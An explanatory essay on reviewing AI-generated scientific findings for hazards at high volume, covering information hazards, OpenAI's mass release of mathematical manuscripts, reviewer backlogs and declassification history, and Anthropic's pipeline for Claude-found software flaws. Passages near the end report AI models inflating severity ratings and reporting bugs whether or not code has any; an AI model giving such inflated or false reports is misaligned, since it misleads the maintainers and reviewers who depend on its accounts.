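# Reviewing AI-generated scientific findings for hazards at high volume

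## What hazard review decides and what counts as a finding

Hazard review is the process of deciding whether publishing a scientific result would give dangerous help to someone who wants to do harm. It does not assess whether the result is correct. Governments do something similar when they examine secret records for release, as do software companies when they decide when to announce a flaw in a program. Traditionally, a person reads each item before deciding. AI systems that do research make this practice harder to sustain, because one system can produce results faster than a staff of experts can read them.

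### A scientific AI and its custodian

One design for such a system is the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. Bengio and colleagues foresee it being used first as a tool for human scientists, in healthcare and other fields.

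The Scientist AI is still a research programme. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on the design, announced a mathematical safety case for it in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The system's freedom from agency would be a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (roughly, what a system is able to do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while pursuing intelligence. Bengio agreed in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the idea is more compatible with agency than people had thought, and that this misunderstanding came partly from how he had presented it.

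For hazard review this dispute matters less than one might expect. A system that can only answer questions can still answer one about how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and whoever reads the answer can act on it. Limiting what the machine can do closes the machine's own route to causing harm and leaves the reader's route open. So somebody has to decide which answers leave the building. Call that body the custodian: it runs the scientific AI and decides what happens to its findings, where a finding is one result put forward for publication, such as a proof, a predicted molecule, a mechanism or a software flaw. (Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second instance of the Scientist AI could block some outputs, which would make the AI a judge of its own findings.)

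### What makes a finding hazardous, and what the custodian can do

The standard term for the danger, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards by the form the information takes, and three of the forms apply directly to scientific findings. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable developer could develop without further help; sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent way of doing harm, even one already published, because an adversary would otherwise have to search for it among countless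 others.

The custodian has five possible decisions about a finding:

- Publish: everyone gets the whole finding now.
- Delay: everyone gets the whole finding later, for example after a company has repaired the flaw it describes.
- Redact: everyone gets the finding with parts removed, for example a conclusion without the procedure.
- Restrict: only chosen readers, such as vetted laboratories, get the whole finding.
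- Withhold: nobody outside the custodian gets it.

Which response can work depends on the kind of hazard. Redaction suits a data hazard, since the custodian can remove the sequence and still publish the biology. It does little against an idea hazard, because the title alone may reveal the idea. With attention hazards, reviewers can't clear a finding just because its ingredients are already public. They also have to ask whether it singles out one potent route from many unremarkable ones. Concealment can itself draw attention, since, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A custodian who publishes several hundred findings and visibly redacts two shows adversaries which two to investigate.

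The custodian can over-withhold, by keeping back a finding it could safely have published, or under-withhold, by publishing one it should have kept back. Intermediate decisions can produce milder forms of either error, such as a redaction that cuts too much or too little. Both errors are hard to learn from. Nobody can recall a dangerous finding once others have copied it, and the custodian may never find out that the finding contributed to an attack. Over-withholding is even harder to detect, because outsiders cannot complain about the absence of a treatment they have never heard of. A custodian can easily avoid one error completely by publishing everything or publishing nothing, so we learn little about a review process from a low rate of one error until we know the rate of the other.

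### The release of 6 October 2026

The clearest example of research at volume comes from a different kind of system, an unreleased internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had produced. The Free Press Journal, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped related manuscripts into 372 families. Besides its main result, a family may contain supporting arguments, further results that follow from it, or different proofs of the same statement. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and each took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is publicly available. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, and stress that the estimate is rough.

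The number of published results had climbed quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August, after a single one in May. The jump from ten to 372 overstates how much the models had improved, because the ten were a selection, but people who review what the company publishes did face an increase that large.

Even specialists found the October release hard to read. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo called just going through its list of summaries overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close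 to his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, cover the advice the company took from an independent group of mathematicians, its procedures for revisions and citations, and its plans for better exposition. They do not describe a hazard check, and neither do the accounts of the release in The Free Press Journal and Business Standard.

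### Correctness is a separate question

OpenAI checked many of the results for correctness, but such a check settles little about whether they could be misused. The company published formal versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the principal results have such a version. Hindustan Times counts 127 solved problems with checking code, which is 34% of 372. The sources may have counted different things, or counted on different days, since OpenAI said it would keep adding formal versions.

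A successful Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release. They see little room for trickery in the most celebrated result, a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero (a question tied to the spacing of prime numbers), because its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. In general, though, mathematicians still have to judge the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result, as the Indian newspaper Mint notes.

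None of this bears on harm. Leech and colleagues call the zeta result unprecedented if true, but they rate its practical use at zero because it removes randomness from some algorithms that already have fast versions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports a claim that OpenAI's models have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems have no algorithm much faster than a search whose length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The Turkish broadcaster says that Lean confirmed OpenAI's results. A hazard reviewer would still want to know whether the refutation comes with an algorithm that runs fast on problems of realistic size, and whether anyone could use it to break the ciphers that protect bank transfers, neither of which the Lean certificate would show.

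Hazard review is not wholly independent of correctness review, because false findings are usually less hazardous. A toxin recipe that does not work needs less protection than one that does, although a failed attempt can still point a skilled reader in a useful direction. Knowing which findings are true would therefore help a hazard reviewer a great deal, but errors can surface after publication. On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It revised fourteen more. The earlier versions of corrected papers stay public, The Free Press Journal reports. This is good practice for correcting errors, since a wrong proof does little damage in the meantime and the record shows who fixed what. It would be useless for containing hazards, because the dangerous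 version would remain available to anyone who wanted it. Hazard review therefore has to finish before publication, when most of the outside experts who could judge whether the finding is true have not yet seen it.

The two reviews also pull in different directions on openness. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind them, according to Business Standard. That helps anyone who wants to check or reproduce a result. In a hazardous field a prompt that reliably yields a dangerous finding may be worth more to an attacker than the finding, and the custodian would have to review it too. (In the October release, Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.)

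*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists dual-use risk and publication flooding as separate problems in governing AI scientists. Dual-use risk is the chance that a system built for research lowers the barrier to harmful capabilities. Publication flooding happens when machines write plausible manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. The paper's remedies for dual-use risk apply mostly to the system: limits on what it can do, tests by people who try to misuse it, and evaluation before deployment. A custodian who reviews individual findings has to deal with both problems together, because the volume of manuscripts that overwhelms referees also overwhelms the people looking for hazards.

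### Manuscript, family or question

The size of that flood depends on what the custodian counts, and the October release allows at least three ways of counting. The last column of the table shows the base rate, the share of all items under review that are hazardous. It is calculated, purely for illustration, as if exactly one item of the given kind were hazardous.

| Unit of review | Decisions for the October release | Base rate if one item is hazardous |
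| --- | --- | --- |
| Manuscript | 722 | 0.14% |
| Family of results | 372 | 0.27% |
| Question posed | about 4,000 | 0.025% |

The manuscript is the obvious unit of review because readers download it and reviewers can redact it, but it often depends on other manuscripts. The release includes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and Leech and colleagues note that its proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four papers cite the zeta result. The sign error of 7 October spread through a dependency like these. Hazards could spread the same way, since two papers that each look harmless might together supply a working method, and a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to stop it. Alternative proofs cause the opposite problem, because withholding one manuscript achieves nothing if a colleague clears a different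 proof of the same result.

Reviewing by family deals with most of this. It also nearly halves the number of decisions, because a family contains 1.9 manuscripts on average, but someone still has to read every manuscript. The main weakness is that OpenAI grouped its manuscripts as related results, and results that are dangerous in combination may not be in the same mathematical family. Large families can also lead to over-withholding. If one manuscript in a family of five is hazardous and the custodian withholds all five, it wrongly withholds four.

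Questions are short, so a reviewer could get through them quickly, and a custodian could even approve them before any answers exist. But there are far more of them. Only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems led to a published family, so about nine in ten reviews would have concerned questions with nothing to publish. If the custodian waits for the answers and reviews only the questions that produced something, the count falls back to 372. The more serious objection is that a harmless question can have a dangerous answer. People also may not have written all the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model poses problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model generates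 questions as well as answers, and the number of people available to think up questions no longer limits how many there are.

Unsolved problems could also count as findings. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. This would be useful for science and would add some 3,600 items to the release.

The family looks like the best unit for the decision, as long as the reviewer can still redact or withhold a single manuscript within it and someone groups the manuscripts by what a reader could do with them together. Grouping them this way takes more work than sorting by topic and requires someone to look across the whole release. The choice of unit also changes any figures the custodian reports. If the custodian withholds one family of five manuscripts, it has withheld 0.3% of the October release counting by family, or 0.7% counting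 by manuscript.

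## How a backlog forms when findings outnumber reviewers

Once a custodian has chosen a unit of review, three numbers determine whether its staff can keep up: how many findings arrive each month, how many hours one review takes, and how many hours the reviewers have in total each month. Dividing the total hours by the hours per review gives the staff's capacity, the number of findings they can decide in a month. When more findings than that arrive, the backlog grows by the difference each month until one of the three numbers changes.

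### Ten thousand findings and twenty reviewers

Suppose a scientific AI produces 10,000 findings a month and a careful review of one takes eight hours. The custodian employs 20 reviewers, who each have 140 hours a month for reviews. These figures are invented, but eight hours isn't much time to review a family of long papers like those in OpenAI's October release.

The reviewers have 2,800 hours a month between them, enough to clear 350 findings. That would nearly have covered the 372 families in the October release, but here it leaves 9,650 findings undecided each month. After a year the backlog is 115,800. If the AI then stopped producing findings, the reviewers would need almost 28 years to catch up.

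Keeping pace with the findings takes 80,000 reviewer-hours a month, or about 571 reviewers. If the custodian kept its staff at 20 reviewers, they could spend about 17 minutes on each finding.

The custodian also has to decide whether to hold or publish the findings nobody has read. If it holds them, it withholds 96.5% of the first month's output, presumably almost all of it harmless. If it publishes them, it releases about ten hazardous findings in the first month, assuming one finding in a thousand is hazardous. So a backlog makes the custodian withhold too much or too little even when the reviewers make no mistakes.

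### Why waits lengthen before capacity is reached

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue to the time items spend in it:

items waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, if 10,000 findings arrive each month and wait half a month on average, about 5,000 are waiting at any moment. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, as long as the queue is stable over the long run. The queue in this section's main example keeps growing, so it has no long-run average wait. If its reviewers work in order of arrival, a finding that arrives at the end of the first month waits about 28 months, and one that arrives at the end of the first year waits about 28 years.

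Even a custodian with enough reviewers can have long waits. In the simplest model of a queue there is one reviewer, findings arrive at random moments, and the time per review varies randomly around its average. Call the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up the load. Then:

average time in the system = average review time ÷ (1 − load)

Time in the system includes both the wait and the review. The last column of the table comes from applying Little's law to the whole system.

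| Load | Review-times in the system | At eight hours a review | Findings in the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 16 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 40 hours | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 80 hours | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 160 hours | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 800 hours | 99 |

Waits for review come from uneven timing. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for a rush on Thursday. At 80% load, reviewers have enough slack to work off a rush fairly soon, but at 95% the next rush often arrives before they have cleared the last one.

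Delays are much shorter with a pool of reviewers. Under the same assumptions, if 20 reviewers share one line and any of them can take any finding, a finding spends about 1.8 review-times in the system on average at 95% load, because the next finding moves up whenever any reviewer finishes. But a virologist can't review cryptography findings, so a staff of specialists behaves more like several small queues, each with its own load.

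Arrivals can also be much more clustered than the model assumes. Members of the public can request a US president's records five years after the presidency ends, and William Bosanko, an official at the National Archives, told CBS News that staff then have a backlog of thousands of requests "almost immediately". OpenAI's October release also came all at once.

### What referrals add

A referral sends an item to another body that has a say in its release, which adds another queue. Suppose a finding has to go through three bodies in turn, each with one reviewer at 80% load. It spends 15 review-times in the system, but only three of those are spent reading it. At 95% load, it spends 60 review-times in the system. The slowest body limits how many findings the whole chain can process, so adding reviewers elsewhere only gets findings to its queue sooner.

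Referrals also take up reviewers' time. If one finding in five in the running example needs a second eight-hour review from the same staff, the average time per finding rises from 8 hours to 9.6, and capacity falls from 350 findings a month to about 290.

US declassification review, which decides which secret records can become public, shows how long such a chain can get. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on secrecy, charted the steps for a 25-year-old record in *Setting Priorities* (2014). Several people at the agency that holds the record review it, and the agency then checks their work. The record moves to the National Archives, where staff assess it again and the Department of Energy samples the collection for nuclear secrets. If the sample contains any, the original agency goes back through the collection page by page. Other agencies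 with an interest in the record then review it one after another, and any of them can refer it to another agency that nobody had listed before. Staff must then index the records that pass and screen them for private information.

Agencies also saved time at the first review by passing or failing each record as a whole instead of redacting it. A single sensitive item therefore kept the entire record secret, and someone had to review the record again when a researcher asked for it.

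The National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that collects declassified documents, wants each historical record to get one review and one decision. It points to the board that reviewed records of the Kennedy assassination as proof that this can work. A single review might be easier for an AI company than for a government, since the company owns its findings and needs no outside agency's agreement to release them. The company would still need internal referrals for a finding that combines, say, virology with aerosol physics.

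### The estimate of two million reviewers

The best-known figure for how far secret records outnumber reviewers comes from *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012), another report by the Public Interest Declassification Board. The Board estimated that one intelligence agency accumulated a petabyte of classified data (a million gigabytes) every 18 months, or about 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets full of text. One full-time employee could review ten cabinets a year, so the Board concluded that the agency would need two million employees to review its petabyte "each year."

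The published figure of two million employees would be right if the agency filled 20 million cabinets a year, but it took 18 months to fill that many. That is about 13.3 million cabinets a year, which would take 1.33 million employees to review, so the published figure is 50% higher than the Board's own inputs support.

The correction hardly matters in practice. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees across the federal government whose main duty is declassification. One agency would have needed almost a thousand times as many. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the whole petabyte was text someone had to read, but even if only 1% of it was, the agency would have needed about 13,300 reviewers, nearly ten times the federal total.

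Staffing did not keep pace with the growth in records. Blanton and Harper (2023), both of the National Security Archive, told a Senate committee that the National Archives' budget had been flat for 30 years after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the electronic records from a single presidency grew at least 3,000-fold, from between 20 and 80 gigabytes under George H. W. Bush (their testimony and its attachment differ) to 250 terabytes under Barack Obama.

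### How the government "retired" 352 million pages

By 2009 the National Archives had a backlog of about 400 million pages that were more than 25 years old and that agencies had already reviewed at least once. According to Archives officials cited in *December 2013 Declassification Deadline Passes* (Aftergood, 2014), the pages did not reach the public because agencies kept asking for further referrals and repeat reviews in case someone had missed something. David Mengel, deputy director of the new National Declassification Center, also blamed an ineffective process between agencies and a lack of standard guidance, according to Federal News Network.

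In December 2009 President Obama ordered the Center to deal with the backlog by the end of 2013. His memorandum allowed further referrals only for records that might reveal a confidential human source or key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. The Center announced on the last day that it had "retired" the whole backlog. By then, a more careful count had lowered the estimate of the backlog's size to 352 million pages.

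In the National Archives' *Bi-annual Report on Operations of the National Declassification Center*, "retired" pages had been through the Center's check on referrals, and agencies had either declassified them or exempted them from declassification, so a retired page was not necessarily released. The report gives these totals for the four years, and the last two rows and the shares are calculated from them.

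| Status at the end of 2013 | Pages | Share of backlog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released to the public | 77.3 million | 22% |
| Fully processed but not released | 53.0 million | 15% |
| Processing not complete | 221.7 million | 63% |

The Center released 59% of the pages it had fully processed. Aftergood gives a higher figure, an estimated 128 million pages on the public shelves. That is closer to the Center's count of fully processed pages than to its count of released pages. One unnamed observer told him that calling the backlog declassified was "an elaborate subterfuge." That seems harsh, because the memorandum had not ordered declassification. Bosanko thought nobody had provided the resources for a full release.

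The Center stopped the cycle of repeat reviews mostly by having agencies review less. Its own report describes risk management, sampling and streamlined procedures. On a typical day, more than 140 experts from other agencies worked there. They were a pool in the sense described above, because they helped search for nuclear secrets even in records unlikely to concern their own agencies. The Center gave page-by-page referrals a lower priority, and in the second half of 2013 agencies completed all referrals for only 26,404 pages. At that pace the full backlog would have taken more than 6,000 years, although this figure is a little unfair to the Center, which had deliberately moved people to other work.

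The faster review was riskier. Bosanko told Aftergood that agencies "had no choice but to accept some risk" of releasing something they would have preferred to withhold. Aftergood reports that even in suspect collections, reviewers examined only a tiny percentage of the records and probably missed some they should have withheld. The Center says that the nuclear check typically required page-level review. Both may be right if reviewers used samples to choose which collections to read in full. Either way, the government reduced over-withholding partly by accepting more under-withholding, and the Center's totals don't show how much more.

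### Waiting times now

A backlog can grow even when staff nearly keep up, as the most recent figures from the National Archives show. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for federal records, and the agency's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Report* lists 5,107 pending requests at the start of the year. Another 27,797 arrived and staff processed 27,511, or 99% as many, so the number pending rose by 286 to 5,393.

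Little's law would suggest an average wait of about ten weeks, but that describes hardly any real request. The Archives sorts requests into tracks. It took a median of 3 days over simple requests and 1,384 days over complex ones. These appear to be working days, since an appeal from October 2012 shows as 3,198 days old, so the median complex request took about five and a half years. The separate queue for appeals against refusals barely moves: 75 arrived, staff processed two, and 342 were pending at the end of the year. (The government-wide panel that hears appeals about classification had about 1,200 cases pending a year earlier.)

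This kind of sorting would help a custodian too. Reviewers could clear the obviously harmless findings in minutes instead of leaving them waiting behind the difficult ones. But the difficult ones would still need long reviews, and the hazardous findings are likely to be among them.

Requests for classified presidential records have some of the longest waits. In January 2022 the George W. Bush Library (2022) told Thomas Blanton that 370 requests were ahead of his, and Blanton and Harper put the expected wait at 12 years. In 2024 the library told another researcher that 673 requests were ahead of hers and estimated the same wait. These figures work out to about 31 and 56 requests a year, so the estimates must be rough. The National Security Archive (2024) sued over the delay that November, seeking transcripts of conversations between Bush and Vladimir Putin.

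The same group calculated a much longer figure from page counts. The Bush and Obama libraries had an estimated 311 million pages in their request backlogs, and the National Security Archive says that the National Archives could declassify 500,000 pages a year in response to such requests. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take 622 years, so most of those pages will stay unread.

Some of these delays have little to do with reading. The Bush library's estimates, for example, include time for representatives of the former and current presidents to assert privilege. Delay also does less damage in a government backlog than it would in a custodian's, because a secret about a 1988 negotiation usually becomes safer to release with age, while a new treatment for a disease is worth most on the day someone discovers it.

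### Would hiring solve it?

A staff of 571 reviewers is large, but a company that can pay for 10,000 findings a month can probably afford it. At an assumed $100 an hour, an eight-hour review costs $800, which is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for producing one of OpenAI's results. Reviewing all 10,000 findings would cost about $8 million a month.

Staff numbers affect backlogs. The Office of Government Information Services, the federal ombudsman for information requests, compared 25 departments and agencies over one year in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% and their backlogs rose by 27%. Other things changed in the same year, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the increase, but backlogs should grow when fewer people handle requests.

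Hiring only some of the reviewers needed slows the backlog's growth but does not stop it. If the custodian in the example increases its staff tenfold, to 200 reviewers, it clears 3,500 findings a month. Its backlog still grows by 6,500 a month, only a third less than before.

New reviewers also take up experienced reviewers' time before they add capacity. Suppose each recruit needs 20 hours a month of an experienced colleague's time. Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 then uses 400 of the original 2,800 hours, and capacity drops from 350 findings a month to 300 until the recruits can decide on their own. Experienced staff are also easy to lose. OGIS notes that many experienced FOIA staff left government in fiscal year 2025, and Dummermuth (2026) says in the *Fiscal Year 2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* that retirements and staff cuts interrupted the National Archives' meetings with open-government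 groups.

A trained reviewer's value depends on their field. If 5% of the 10,000 findings concern viruses, the custodian needs about 29 virologists to keep up. With ten, it clears 175 of those 500 findings a month and the virology backlog grows by 325, however many reviewers it hires in other fields. The shortage will probably be worst in the fields where mistakes are most dangerous, because relatively few people know those fields well enough to see what an attacker could do with a new result.

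Government staffing figures don't show how many such people exist. Declassification reviewers mostly apply written guidance to old records, while a hazard reviewer has to anticipate how something new could be used. The nearest federal equivalent may be prepublication review, in which officials check what current and former employees want to publish. The Information Security Oversight Office counts 58 full-time equivalents doing that work, about a tenth of what the example requires. Each extra reviewer is also another person who could leak the dangerous findings.

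Sometimes the delay lies in authorizing release, and more reviewers would not shorten it. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) urges the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting on al-Qaeda, which the 9/11 Commission prepared more than 20 years ago. A reviewer could read it in under an hour. The Board treats the case as a sign of wider failings and asks for modernization as well as money. A custodian could likewise hire all the virologists it wanted and still have a backlog of findings if nobody was willing to approve publication.

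Even 571 reviewers would have been enough only if output stayed at that month's rate. If the AI then produced 20,000 findings a month, the custodian would need about 1,143 reviewers. OpenAI's published output far more than doubled between August and October, and few employers could recruit, vet and train several hundred specialists in two months.

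## Software flaws found by AI: a review queue already in operation

A real queue of AI-generated findings has been waiting for human reviewers since early 2026, unlike the hypothetical 10,000 findings a month in the last section. Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to search for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. An unrepaired flaw is directly hazardous because anyone who knows about it can attack the computers that run the program.

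Anthropic did much of this work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and did not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave about 50 partner organizations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running counts of what happens to the findings.

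### From candidate to patch

A finding normally goes through five steps:

1. Claude produces a candidate, which is a crash or a hypothesis about a flaw that nobody has checked.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity as critical, high, medium or low and writes a report.
3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately. (Anthropic calls this "disclosed", although the public still knows nothing.)
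4. The maintainers write and release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details.

One flaw that went through this process was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that would have let someone forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. By May the maintainers had patched the flaw, but Anthropic was still withholding its technical analysis.

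Under the policy in force in 2026, flaws are published 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever is sooner. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it. They may not have long, because Anthropic turned one known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack in under a day, using less than $2,000 of computing.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target disclosure deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. An earlier patch brings the disclosure date forward, though Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before giving full technical details. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.

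### Reports that skip the outside firms

Many findings reach maintainers without being validated first. In an early case, three Anthropic researchers validated a single flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser before reporting it, and by then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. According to Anthropic, a Mozilla researcher encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each finding.

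In May, Anthropic used this direct route only when maintainers asked for it. By November, Anthropic also used it for other reasons, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent so far (63%) had gone direct. This is in tension with Anthropic's disclosure policy, which states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed every finding it reports.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends model-written reports directly to projects that sign up. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Only one was invalid, but another eleven repeated known issues or other findings. The scanner's reports carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

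When reports skip the firms, the maintainers have to do the checking. In early October, Anthropic said that maintainers who had asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). On 2 November, the total for direct reports was only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had found many duplicates among its reported findings and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. So maintainers had probably received more than a thousand reports that were duplicates or that Anthropic later withdrew.

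### Hashes for findings still under wraps

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, including those it can't yet describe. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a document. Anyone who has the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash.

Anthropic first publishes a hash of a document that names the project, describes the flaw, and gives the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It normally publishes the document itself once the disclosure window closes. If the document matches the hash, readers know that Anthropic hasn't changed it since computing the hash.

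A custodian could likewise publish hashes of the scientific findings it withholds. Outsiders would learn how many there were without learning what they were about, which isn't possible with a visible redaction. But they couldn't tell the hash of a worthless document from the hash of a dangerous one, and the custodian could leave findings off the list. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, far fewer than the number of candidates. If the custodian never published a finding, outsiders could never check its hash.

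Outsiders use the ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Earlier, in June, Garrity had counted ten undisclosed findings already past the 90-day window.

### The counts in May and November

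The dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and the May figures from an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic (2026). The last column shows the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two versions.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
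| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers, both routes | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of candidates the firms had reviewed rose from 8% by May to 17% by November, but the number of unreviewed candidates grew by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. A custodian that reported only the reviewed share would seem to be catching up. At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need a little over three years to clear the backlog even if Claude found nothing more.

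The May count includes only flaws found by Mythos Preview, while the November count includes those found by other Claude models, going back to November 2025. Some of the increase in candidates and reviews may therefore come from older work that Anthropic added later.

The backlog grew very unevenly. For the 26 August update, Garrity gives 26,153 candidates and EconoTimes gives 5,008 reviews, which leaves 21,145 unreviewed, only 26 more than in May. The firms had therefore almost kept pace over the summer. Nearly all the growth came in the next ten weeks, when candidates arrived at about 174 a day and reviews slowed to about 20. The wider count probably doesn't explain this jump, because the dashboard already mentioned other Claude models when Garrity quoted it around the end of August. At the autumn rate of review, clearing the backlog would take more than four years.

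The firms also have less work left than the number of unreviewed candidates suggests. Some of those candidates have gone straight to maintainers, and others are probably duplicates, since Anthropic marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as repeats of its own findings. Even if a quarter of the unreviewed candidates needed no review, reviewing the rest at the average rate would take more than two years.

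### How good are the unread candidates?

The firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the firms probably didn't review a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, raised this objection about the May figures. Echo is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in how people see tools like Anthropic's.

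Anthropic's own figures support Echo on this point. In May, Claude had rated 27% of the candidates high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, while the outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 candidates of any severity. Anthropic's staff did a small number of the 1,752 assessments, but high and critical candidates must still have made up roughly nine in ten of those the firms reviewed. The firms were right to prioritize the candidates rated most severe, but their results are weak evidence about the rest.

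The unread candidates could well be worse. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, found that AI models asked to look for bugs report them whether or not the code has any. Its paper *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls this bias "ruinous" for a queue in which people have to dismiss every speculative finding. Cloudflare rates Mythos Preview as clearly better than earlier models, and it uses a second AI agent to try to disprove each finding before a person sees it.

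The "valid" category also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubted the rate partly because the ledger then had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. He also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, though it covers only five findings from Mythos, too few to support a firm conclusion. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

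The rise in the rate from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November is weak evidence that the models improved. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of valid findings rose by 1,433, but the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone can't account for that, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count.

### Sorting the queue by the model's own ratings

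In a queue this long, the order of review matters almost as much as the speed, and it depends heavily on Claude's severity ratings. Echo compared those ratings with independent scores and the maintainers' own ratings for the 27 published flaws that had CVE numbers (public identifiers for software flaws). Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated critical was still considered critical after the comparison.

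Claude's mistakes often came from not knowing how people use the software. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated tasks, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. In a later version of the ledger, Garrity also found that Claude's ratings tended to be higher than the maintainers'. Of the flaws listed with both ratings, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two severity bands, while maintainers had put 51.3% there.

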